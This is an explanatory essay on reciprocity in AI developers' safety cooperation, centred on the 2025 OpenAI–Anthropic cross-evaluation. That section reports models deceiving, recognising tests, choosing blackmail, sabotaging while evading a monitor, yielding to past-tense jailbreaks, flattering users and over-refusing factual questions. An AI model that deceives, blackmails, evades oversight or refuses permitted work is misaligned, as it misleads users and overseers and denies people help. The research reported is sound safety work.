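# Reciprocity in safety cooperation between AI developers

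## What counts as a balanced exchange between AI developers?

Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, compete for customers, staff and computing power, but some also work together on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and several companies exchange safety information through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. By September 2026, OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Reciprocity here means the relation between what each company gives the others and what it gets in return. Few of the contracts are public, and most of what outsiders know comes from company announcements and the press.

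When two AI developers agree to test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, each one's testers need a way to run the other's model, enough computing power to run it many times, and a contact at the other company who will answer questions about odd results. Providing these things equally does not necessarily make the exchange fair, because opening a model widely partly benefits the developer that owns it. That developer receives the test results and can then repair the faults. The company with the better tests may therefore be the more generous partner even if it gives less access to its own model.

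### The forms that cooperation takes

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a study of American antitrust law, describes seven forms of cooperation between developers, including mutual testing.

| Form | What the developers do | Benefit Felstead expects |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Develop and run standard safety tests, including attacks on each other's models | Finds dangerous behaviour that one company's blind spots would hide |
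| Incident sharing | Tell each other about safety incidents and near misses | Fewer repeated mistakes, earlier detection |
| Exchange of methods | Pass on evaluation metrics, good practice and techniques for making models behave as intended | Faster adoption, less duplicated work |
| Pooled computing power | Share infrastructure for safety work | Faster and more intensive tests, help for smaller developers |
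| Joint model development | Build models together for use in safety evaluation | Common tools, easier comparison |
| Agreed pause | Stop development when a model breaches a safety threshold | Time to investigate and repair |
| Standard-setting | Write and adopt open technical standards | A higher common baseline that outsiders can audit |

Of these forms, joint testing has already happened and standard-setting is under way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In September 2026, those three and three other companies also signed a White House accord under which they meet regularly on standards and best practices, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. In November, OpenAI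 proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

An agreed pause differs from the other exchanges because each company contributes mainly by giving something up. Felstead describes a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses, and the other developers are notified and pause work on similar models too. Under the same rule, a developer whose own models had passed every test would have to pause work because a rival's model failed, while a developer with nothing similar in progress would lose nothing.

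### Facilities, personnel and information

In the other forms, developers exchange three kinds of resources. *Facilities* are computing power, access to models, and secure environments for running tests. *Personnel* means the time of researchers who run tests, employees on secondment (lent to the partner for a period), and engineers who answer questions. *Information* covers results, methods, incident reports, and model internals, such as the numerical parameters a model has learned.

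Each of these can vary in depth. The shallowest model access is the service that any paying customer can use. Deeper access includes unreleased models, and deeper still is access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Felstead sees a possible shortfall in the 2025 exercise because the two companies tested only models that were already public.

OpenAI agreed in the autumn of 2026 to give extensive access to four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what an evaluation needs, they get checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's researchers are also to work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs. None of the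 four firms is a rival frontier developer, which probably explains much of OpenAI's willingness to share. A competitor with the source code and training data would learn how to build the product as well as how to check it.

Personnel is the easiest of the three to leave vague. A developer that promises to answer its partner's questions might call the same afternoon or send a two-line email two weeks later. A tester with three weeks to work will get much less out of the email.

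A developer can cut off a partner's computing time or account access, but it cannot take back a method once the partner's staff have understood it. The developer still has the method too, so it loses at most an advantage over the partner, and for some kinds of safety knowledge that advantage may have been small.

### Identical terms, comparable access, balanced benefits

People often run together three different tests of whether an exchange is balanced.

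There are three ways to judge whether an exchange between AI developers is balanced. The first is whether *identical terms* bind both sides. The second is whether each side gets *comparable access*, meaning facilities, personnel and information of similar kind, depth and timeliness. The third is the *benefit balance*, which is how each side's gains from the collaboration, minus what it gives up, compare with the other's.

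An agreement can pass the first test and fail the second, because identical terms can let one developer learn much more than the other. Suppose A and B agree that each may test the other's best model through the ordinary customer interface. A's interface shows the full written reasoning that its model produces before an answer, while B's shows only a short summary. B's testers can check the reasoning for signs that it led to a deceptive answer, but A's testers have to guess from the summary and the answer.

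Even if both interfaces show everything, making access comparable, the companies may not benefit equally. Suppose A's staff find twelve faults in B's model and B's staff find two in A's. B learns of more faults that it can fix, so in one sense it gains more, but it also gets worse publicity if the companies publish the results. B's staff may have found fewer faults because A's model is safer or because they are weaker testers. In the second case, A spent staff time on a thorough examination of B's model and received a cursory one of its own. Even if the findings are equally good, one company may have more people able to act on them. Economists call this ability to take in and use outside knowledge absorptive capacity.

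An exchange can also fail the first two tests and pass the third. If A has spare computing power but no specialists in biological weapons risk, and B has the specialists but lacks computing power, A can lend computing time and B can lend two specialists for a month. The terms and the access differ, but both companies may gain much more than they give up.

Of the three, comparable access is probably the most useful to write into an agreement. Identical wording is easy to check but guarantees little. Net benefit is what the companies care about, but they can't observe each other's gains, and each has a reason to understate its own. Comparable access guarantees more than identical wording and is easier to check than net benefit, because someone can list the models, features and hours each company provides, and how quickly it provides them, and compare the lists.

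### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

A need not look only to B for its return, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), an article in *International Organization* about how governments cooperate when no higher authority enforces their agreements. Its abstract defines *specific reciprocity* as the exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. Under *diffuse reciprocity*, the parties define equivalence less strictly, a party may regard its partners as a group, and norms of obligation matter more.

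Between AI developers, specific reciprocity means that each contribution has a defined return from the same partner. Diffuse reciprocity means contributing to a group without a matched return, expecting that others will also contribute over time. Keohane took this distinction partly from the sociologist Peter Blau, who separated economic exchange, in which the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust, from social exchange, which is looser and sequential. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that the party that moves first in a sequential exchange can be exploited and so has to trust the other.

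A two-party test suits specific reciprocity because each company has one partner, the companies can describe the return in advance, and they can remove most of the risk of going first by opening their models to each other on the same day.

Matching contributions is harder in a pool of many members. The Frontier Model Forum had six members when Felstead wrote, and matching their contributions pair by pair would take fifteen separate accounts. Incidents are also irregular. A member that has had a quiet quarter has no incident to report, and a rule that members must share a warning to receive one would leave it uninformed, which is bad for safety and no fairer. Keohane writes in a note that under diffuse reciprocity, cooperation depends on the group continuing to function and not on what any particular member does. This allows free-riding, which means taking the benefit of a shared resource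 without contributing a fair part to it. Under specific reciprocity, the parties can spend their time arguing about what equals what. Keohane thought neither was a perfect formula, and saw certain institutions, mainly in international trade, as attempts to get some of the benefits of both.

### Why balance matters, and when a gift is enough

A company that keeps giving more than it gets has an obvious reason to stop. Well before it stops, it may become less candid, and the standard model of the problem is a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let C stand for opening a model fully and answering questions frankly, and D for holding back. In the notation Keohane uses, with A's move written first, A's order of preference is

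DC > CC > DD > CD.

A would most like to hold back while B opens up, and would least like the reverse. B's preferences mirror A's. If they meet only once, each does better by holding back whatever the other does, so both hold back (DD), though both would prefer mutual openness (CC). Repetition helps because A can respond to B's evasions in the next round. But if both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to be frank in it, so neither has a reason to be frank in the round before, and so on back to the start. Keohane adds that even a small amount of uncertainty about the other player can make reciprocity rational again. If the model fits, developers have little reason to be candid in a one-off pilot when they don't expect another to follow.

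If B's testers get only a shallow look at A's model, A loses as well as B, because the faults they would have found with a closer look stay in a product that A sells to the public.

This dilemma arises only if a developer gains by holding back, though, and that is doubtful for a good part of safety work. In the second Singapore Consensus on research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hold that sharing much of what safety research teaches "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". Suppose A loses almost nothing by telling B how to detect a fault, and would suffer from new regulation or lost public trust if B's model caused a disaster. Then A is better off telling B regardless of what B does in return, and insisting on something in return would only delay the warning.

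More than a hundred people, some of them from frontier developers, contributed to the Consensus, and its claim about cost is a shared judgement that was not based on measurement. The Consensus also makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which would cover most source code, training data and model internals. The case for giving without return is therefore good for incident reports and test methods, but much weaker for deep access to a model.

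Trade negotiators have had the same argument. In a 1984 lecture that Keohane cites, Arthur Dunkel, then head of the world trade agreement GATT, complained that the search for reciprocity threatened to set back the removal of trade barriers, since a country that keeps its own barriers up because others do only adds to its costs. Keohane replies that delay can still be politically prudent if it induces others to lower their barriers sooner. A developer could make the same case for delaying a safety method, but people are exposed to the unrepaired fault while it waits.

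OpenAI has promised a far larger gift in its 2018 charter. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

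It is less clear than it was whether the promise still holds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement published by OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, leaves it out. Altman expects only that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported the omission under a heading to the effect that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because the promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, in its original wording as a commitment. Altman does not withdraw or mention the promise, although he undertakes to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change.

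As written, the promise fails the tests of identical terms and comparable access, since OpenAI asks nothing of the project it would assist. OpenAI would still benefit by its own standard, because its charter counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build AGI that benefits everyone. A case-by-case agreement could also give OpenAI something in return, or it could reduce the help OpenAI provides. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety", which is narrower than helping a rival finish building AGI.

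In practice, nobody can tell when the promise falls due, because OpenAI has not defined a value-aligned project or said how close to building AGI one must be. Felstead observes that there is little point in worrying that OpenAI will change its criteria when it has not set any. The charter also doesn't name an outside judge, so a rival that wanted the assistance would first have to persuade OpenAI that it qualified.

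## Did the OpenAI and Anthropic tests of 2025 give both sides comparable access?

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. A companion report (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of two Anthropic models.

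The two companies had similar access on most of the points they disclosed, with the clear exception of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's testers could read Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic's testers could not read that of OpenAI's models. Neither report reproduces the agreement behind the exercise, so outsiders know its terms only from the companies' descriptions.

### The access record

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface software developers use to send text to a model and get its output. The API leaves out some of the instructions and filters that a consumer product such as ChatGPT can add. Each company also relaxed some of its *model-external safeguards*, the filters and monitors a developer places around a model rather than behaviour trained into it. Otherwise, a filter might have blocked a test question about explosives before the model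 could answer or refuse, and the test would have measured the filter instead of the model.

| | Anthropic testing OpenAI's models | OpenAI testing Anthropic's models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Unequal in number |
| Release status | All public | All public | Equal |
| Route | Public API | Public API | Equal |
| Safeguards | OpenAI relaxed some external filters | Anthropic relaxed some external filters | Equal in kind, extent not disclosed |
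| Reasoning text | Testers could not use tests that needed it | Testers read it and quoted it | Unequal |
| Tools | Mostly tool commands typed into the conversation, with built-in API support in one set of tests | Agent tasks with tools, technical set-up not described | Not disclosed |
| Staff contact | Three named OpenAI employees helped | OpenAI thanks Anthropic's researchers as a group | Not disclosed |
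| Timing | June and early July 2025 | Same period, by Anthropic's account | Equal, days of testing not disclosed |
| Review of results | Saw OpenAI's results before publication | Saw Anthropic's results before publication | Equal, length of review not disclosed |

Some of the "equal" marks rest on a single sentence in each report. Each company says it relaxed "some" filters but doesn't list them, so one could have relaxed a single filter and the other nearly all of its filters.

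The difference in the number of models looks less important. Anthropic chose its four from a longer list on OpenAI's API to sample the most widely used models. OpenAI does not explain why it chose two, but neither report suggests that Anthropic refused a request for a third.

Staff contact is the hardest kind of access to judge. Bowman and colleagues thank D. Sculley, Kai Y. Xiao and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI for facilitating the exercise, along with Marius Hobbhahn of the independent evaluator Apollo Research. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, so the work probably had senior support. But Bowman and colleagues do not say what any of the four did, how many hours they gave or how quickly they answered questions.

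The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings. This let each company point out badly configured tests, but also argue against unflattering findings. Neither discloses whether it asked for changes.

### Why Anthropic's testers saw less

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Some of Anthropic's tests require reading that text, and Bowman and colleagues could not use them on OpenAI's models because the text was private. OpenAI, by contrast, had access to Claude's reasoning and published passages of it.

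One of those passages shows what testers can learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's testers put a password in the model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4 identified the request as an attempt at manipulation and concluded that it should not reveal the password, but then revealed it anyway. A tester who saw only the answer would have recorded a failure without knowing whether the model had missed the trick or had spotted it and still leaked the password. A developer would presumably fix those two faults differently.

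Access to the reasoning text matters even more in tests for deception. OpenAI compared the reasoning of o3 and Opus 4 when both had behaved deceptively. When o3 was going to lie, its reasoning typically included an explicit statement that it would. Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret because it often lacked words associated with lying, even when the model went on to mislead. Anthropic's testers could not have made this comparison because, unlike OpenAI, they did not have the reasoning of both companies' models.

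They were also less likely to notice when a model treated the exercise as a test. OpenAI found passages in which Opus 4 and o3 each concluded that the situation was probably a test, and a model that reaches this conclusion may behave better than it otherwise would. Without the reasoning text, a tester has to rely on the model to mention its suspicion in the answer.

This does not show that OpenAI broke a promise or turned down a request. Bowman and colleagues do not say whether Anthropic asked for the text. A simpler explanation is that both companies agreed to use the public APIs, which showed different things. This resembles the case of A and B in the previous section, where identical terms led to unequal access. OpenAI also does not disclose whether it received Claude's complete reasoning or a condensed version, so the gap may have been somewhat narrower than the quoted passages suggest.

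Other gaps came from Anthropic's own tools. Its testers left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the type of API that their internal tools supported best, and they wanted to change those tools as little as possible. OpenAI had not withheld the model. If anything, the omission disadvantaged OpenAI, which got no findings about o3-pro.

A similar problem arose in tests that required a model to use tools, for example to run a command on a computer. Anthropic had built its scaffold (the software that runs the conversation and passes on the model's commands) for Claude. In most tests it asked OpenAI's models to type tool commands as specially marked text, although OpenAI's API has a dedicated mechanism for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and ending their turn before issuing the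 command. Anthropic says its own set-up was "almost certainly" to blame. Anthropic also lacked the infrastructure to carry a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which put o3 and o4-mini at a further disadvantage.

So Anthropic's testers had less to work with than OpenAI's, but only part of the shortfall was a matter of what OpenAI gave them.

### What Anthropic ran

Anthropic's largest test used one model to question another. A variant of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", played the user and invented the setting, such as a company's files or a city's water system. It started from 250 short instructions describing situations to explore. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns (16 by each model) and another 250 conversations of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, which didn't identify the model being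 tested except in the rare cases where a model named itself.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with drug synthesis, spyware and attacks on sporting events, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own best models or better on most of these measures. o3 was also the only one of the six models without a sycophancy problem, meaning a tendency to flatter users and go along with their beliefs. But it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4.

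Anthropic also had a different questioner, Claude Sonnet 4, investigate each model 50 times without a list of scenarios. Each investigation took around a hundred turns and half an hour. In these investigations o3 did no better than the two Claude models, so its good results depended partly on which test Anthropic used.

In a third set of tests, the model was placed in fictional scenarios where it could commit harmful acts such as blackmail. In a version that Anthropic had modified for the reasoning models, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Because of the modification, these rates cannot be compared with those of the other models. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating the scenarios as proof that such behaviour occurs, not as a measure of how often it does.

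The fourth test, SHADE-Arena, gave a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, which it had to complete without a monitoring model noticing. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to its own tooling, which dropped the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns and so made them less capable at everything. OpenAI therefore learned less about how well its models can evade oversight than the chart of results suggests.

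### What OpenAI ran

OpenAI grouped its tests under four headings. The first, instruction hierarchy, covers whether a model puts the deploying company's instructions ahead of a user's. On one of the password tests, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 at following their instructions when a user pushed against those instructions over several turns.

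To test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were generally robust, but they were vulnerable to questions put in the past tense. For example, they would presumably refuse to give the best ways to promote racism, but when asked what had worked historically, they answered, adding a disclaimer. Both models' raw scores were a little below those of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI then read a large selection of the errors by hand and concluded that most of this gap came from its automatic grader, which tended to mark Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures.

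The best-known figure from the exercise comes from the tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), in which the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. On a set of short factual questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of those about music and 33% of those about history. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more false statements. On questions about real people, o3 also gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models. OpenAI had switched off web browsing for these tests, and all the models do extremely well on such questions with browsing on. The 70% figure therefore comes from a stress test and does not show how often Claude refused ordinary users.

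The last category was scheming, which covers lying, deliberate underperformance and cheating on a goal. OpenAI and Apollo Research had built 13 simulated workplaces with conflicting goals. In one, a supervisor gives the model access to a restricted tool on condition that it promises not to use it, and the tool then turns out to be very useful. OpenAI ran each task 100 times and averaged the results. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates overall, and the two companies' models barely differed. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average below 25% for every model, but OpenAI's text does not give that figure.

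### Why neither company ranked the models

Both companies advise against using the results to declare a winner. OpenAI says a fair "apples-to-apples" comparison is difficult because access differed and each company is deeply familiar with its own models. Anthropic gives similar reasons and adds that it had problems with tools and reasoning text. It also warns that the absolute scores from its largest test are not meaningful, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of 250 starting instructions.

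Each company also used tests it had developed around its own models, and such tests may well understate the faults of the other company's models. OpenAI's staff had found many of their multi-turn attacks by probing OpenAI's models, then used the same prompts on Claude, whose weak points may lie elsewhere. They had developed almost all the scheming tasks against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults.

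Anthropic ran Claude with extended reasoning switched off in its largest test, while OpenAI mostly left reasoning on when it tested the same model. OpenAI's API also accepts a separate type of instruction, the developer message, that Claude lacks. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 on a test in which the model plays a maths tutor and must not give away the answer. OpenAI left that result out of the comparison, to its own disadvantage.

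These are good reasons, but they also suit both companies, since neither wants to be ranked below the other. Both published findings that favoured their rival, which is evidence that the reasons are sincere. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following instructions. But Anthropic ran what it calls "a selection" of its strongest tests, and outsiders can't tell what either company held back.

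Each company says it learned from both testing and being tested. Anthropic got new evidence about how robust Claude is and how it handles instructions, and found many ways to improve its own tests. OpenAI got outside confirmation that its reasoning models were the more robust ones and that its research priorities were about right. It valued Anthropic's less conventional tests, such as those for whistleblowing, and concluded that more standardised scaffolding would make another round easier. Zaremba thought the right balance on refusals probably lay between the two companies' models, according to the iAfrica article *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

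The effects of the tests are harder to establish. OpenAI points to improvements in GPT-5, which it launched in early August, and Anthropic points to progress on misuse and sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, but neither claims that the tests caused these improvements. Most of the work on GPT-5 must have been finished by the time testing ended, because the model came out about a month later.

### Does it matter that the companies tested only released models?

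Felstead saw the restriction to public models as a possible shortfall and wants deeper collaboration that would allow more proactive monitoring. This argument is strong if the aim is to prevent harm. Customers were already using GPT-4.1 when Anthropic found how readily it helped with dangerous requests. If Anthropic had tested the model before release, OpenAI could have delayed the launch or retrained the model first. Released models also go out of date. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted in August that the tests did not cover GPT-5, which was not available during the testing period.

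In the companies' defence, both used the word "pilot" in their report titles. They had to find out whether their tools would run on each other's models, and Anthropic's trouble with tool commands suggests that it made sense to try this on models whose behaviour was already fairly familiar. Sharing a public model also reveals few secrets. The restriction was even-handed, since neither company gave the other access to an unreleased model. Felstead's criticism concerns the depth of access and does not show that one side got less than the other.

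A developer can let outsiders test a model before its release. Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the US and British government AI safety institutes tested it for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings, according to the American standards agency NIST. ITPro reported that OpenAI's 2026 agreement with Apollo Research also covers some unreleased models. But a rival developer, unlike Apollo or a government institute, could use early access to learn what its competitor was about to launch and how good it was.

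Developers worry about leaks even when the tester is independent. *Embedded evaluators* are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In October 2026, unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared such evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One precaution under discussion was to have the developer's staff watch the evaluators work. A company that wants to supervise a neutral assessor this closely is unlikely to give a competitor access to an unreleased model.

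### A second round that may never have happened

Both companies sounded keen to continue. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, hoped that joint testing would become a "regular practice", and the iAfrica article said that both companies planned to extend it. That article is not fully reliable, since it lists sycophancy among the subjects the exercise had not studied, although Anthropic had tested six models for it. Bowman and colleagues were less enthusiastic in Anthropic's formal report. They expected closely coordinated exercises to be a small part of the company's safety testing, because such exercises take a lot of organising and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use could be more scalable. Relations between the companies had also worsened by then, as Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's commercial access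 to Claude earlier in August.

The next sign of direct testing came a year later, on 21 September 2026, when the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Other outlets passed on the details. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, the companies had discussed a legally binding agreement under which each would get API access to the other's commercial models and neither would keep the other's data.

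The accounts disagree about what became of the deal. Mint described the negotiations as still in progress. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, also wrote of continuing talks and cautioned that nobody had presented the pact as complete. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had reached the contracts stage and then collapsed. Ehsan was writing for an investment site, and the claim needs better support. But the original headline uses the word "neared", and The Information's summary refers to a possible solution in "the recent past", which fits a lapsed negotiation better than an ongoing one.

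By then, OpenAI's wider safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been going on for several weeks, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Cooperation on safety need not include testing each other's models, though. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still found that much of the testing took place inside the companies that build the models.

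As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a completed second round between OpenAI and Anthropic, a comparable exchange between other frontier developers, or any exchange in which one developer tested another's unreleased model. Companies could have run such tests privately, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none took place.

The terms reported in 2026 also weaken the defence that the first exercise was only a pilot. A year later, the companies were discussing a binding contract, but still for access to commercial models through an API. None of the reported terms covers reasoning text. Unless the full draft did, or OpenAI's API had begun to show more of it, Anthropic's testers would have started a second round with the same disadvantage.

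## Why can equal terms leave one side with more of the benefit?

Even if Anthropic's testers had been able to read the reasoning of OpenAI's models in 2025, the two companies might not have learned the same amount from each other. Anthropic's own tools limited what it could do with the access it had, and a clause promising more access would not have removed those limits.

### What a company must know before it can learn

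Cohen and Levinthal argue in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects. They cite psychological research in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood the underlying concepts. They also cite studies in which firms that did their own research made better use of research done by others.

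OpenAI found that Claude was vulnerable to forbidden questions phrased in the past tense. A company with a team already working on such attacks could rewrite its own test questions in the past tense within days, find out which ones got through, and add examples to its model's training. A company without such a team could read the same report without acting on it.

Hiring one good specialist isn't enough for a company to benefit from outside research. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside work and translate it for their colleagues, but point out that the colleagues need enough background to understand the translation. When a field is changing fast and nobody knows where in the firm a finding will be useful, they think it better to expose a fairly broad range of staff to outside knowledge. But an AI developer sharing sensitive results with a competitor will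 usually want as few of the competitor's staff as possible to see them. This restriction will limit the competitor's benefit most when it is hardest to tell who there could use the findings.

The gap between partners can also grow. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that neglects a field early may find it hard to build expertise in it later, so the weaker learner may get less from each exchange and enter the next one further behind. But the weaker learner also has a reason to catch up. According to AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity*, a summary of their article, they found a positive relationship in statistical tests between research spending and spillovers, meaning knowledge that leaks from one firm to others. A company that expects useful safety findings from its partners might therefore hire people who can use them.

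### When partners race to learn

Unequal learning can change which partner needs the other. In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Hamel (1991) analysed nine alliances in detail and found that some partners learned better than others, which altered their relative bargaining power. Suppose A joins an alliance because B's staff can do something that A's cannot. Once A's staff have learned to do it, A can demand better terms or leave, while B may still need what it joined to get. Management researchers call this a learning race.

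Hamel attributed the differences to whether a company intended to learn, how open its partner was, and how receptive its own staff were. An agreement on access can influence the partner's openness, but it can do very little about the company's intent or its staff's receptiveness.

Hamel also doubted that an alliance's stability or length is a good measure of its success. An alliance can last because neither side is learning much, or end because one side has learned all it wanted. So the apparent lack of a second round between OpenAI and Anthropic does not show that the first one disappointed them.

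Nine cases can show that learning races happen, but not how common they are. For a broader measure, Mowery, Oxley and Silverman used patent citations, which identify the earlier patents that a new one builds on. If a firm cites its partner's patents more often after an alliance begins, it has presumably absorbed some of the partner's technology. Absorptive capacity helped explain how much knowledge moved, at least in some alliances. But in a substantial number of alliances, the partners' capabilities grew further apart, which suggests that each had specialised and relied on the other for what it lacked. A developer that lends computing time in return for the help of two biologists may likewise be content to rely on them without learning biology itself.

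Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, in *The Dynamics of Learning Alliances* (1998), argue that partners race to learn from each other because of the kind of benefit at stake. A company earns *private benefits* by applying what it learns from a partner to its own business, outside the alliance. *Common benefits* come from the partners' joint work and go to all of them. If most of the benefits are private, a company does best to learn quickly and leave, because staying would mean continuing to teach a competitor. If most are common, the faster learner has a reason to stay and help the slower one.

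Safety cooperation produces some things that a company can benefit from alone and others whose value depends mostly on other companies using them too. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is valuable to a single company because customers pay for reliability. A shared definition of a serious incident is worth almost nothing until other companies adopt it.

Companies can therefore expect more trouble over the technique than over the definition. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* describes the resulting choice each partner faces between being a good partner and trying to win the race to learn. An open partner contributes most to the joint work but may lose the race. If both hold back for fear of losing, neither can learn much.

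### An illustration with numbers

The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *k* be the value of what a company discloses, to a recipient able to use all of it, and let *a* be the share that the recipient can actually use. When a competitor gains, part of its gain comes at the discloser's expense, for example in lost customers, and *r* is that part. Finally, *s* is a safety benefit that both companies enjoy, such as a lower risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry. When company i deals with company j, its net gain is

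a_i·k_j − r·a_j·k_i + s.

Suppose A and B each disclose knowledge worth 10. A can use 80% of what it receives and B can use 30%. Each developer loses half of what the other gains, so r is 0.5, and the shared safety benefit is 2.

A's gain: 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 + 2 = 8 − 1.5 + 2 = 8.5

B's gain: 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 3 − 4 + 2 = 1

A and B disclosed the same amount on the same terms, but B got less than an eighth as much benefit as A. B is the weaker learner, so it can use little of what A discloses, while A can use most of what B discloses to compete against B.

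| Case | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| No shared safety benefit (s = 0) | 6.5 | −1 | 5.5 |
| B discloses only 3.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| B learns as well as A (a = 0.8 for both) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A competitor's gain costs nothing (r = 0) | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Without the shared safety benefit, B would lose 1 and should refuse the deal. The benefit makes the deal worthwhile for B, but it doesn't change the gap of 7.5 between the companies, because both receive it.

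B could make the gains equal by disclosing less, but this would reduce the total from 9.5 to 7. A better option would be for B to improve its ability to learn, perhaps by having A train its staff. Both companies would then gain 6. A would gain 2.5 less than under the original deal, so it has no reason to offer the training free, but B would gain 5 more and could compensate A from that.

The formula treats *s* as fixed, which probably understates A's interest in B's learning. If the shared benefit is a lower risk of accidents, A's safety knowledge makes B's models safer only if B can use it. A would then lose some of *s* whenever B failed to understand that knowledge.

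### Why a competitor would share an idea honestly

In the illustration, both companies simply disclose what they know. *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a handbook chapter on markets with few sellers, distinguishes two ways to model that decision. In the first, each firm chooses whether to disclose and receives whatever the others disclose either way, as when a developer publishes its tests for anyone to use. In the second, firms share only with those that share in return, so a firm that refuses loses access to the others' information. Two developers that agree to test each other's models fit this second model.

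An agreement can require a company to hand over test results, but it can hardly make researchers share promising ideas. An economic model in which two firms take turns contributing ideas gives one reason why competitors might share them anyway.

Firm A starts with an idea that would lower its costs. It can tell firm B the idea honestly, keep quiet or pass on a useless version. B can think of an improvement only if it hears the real idea, and then does so with probability *p*. B can then tell A the improvement, and so on. Each new idea saves only a fraction β (beta) of what the previous one saved. The two firms compete for a fraction θ (theta) of their customers, and each has its remaining customers to itself.

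A firm keeps all of a cost saving on customers it has to itself. On customers it competes for, it profits only from savings that its competitor lacks, because when both have the same costs, price competition passes the saving on to customers.

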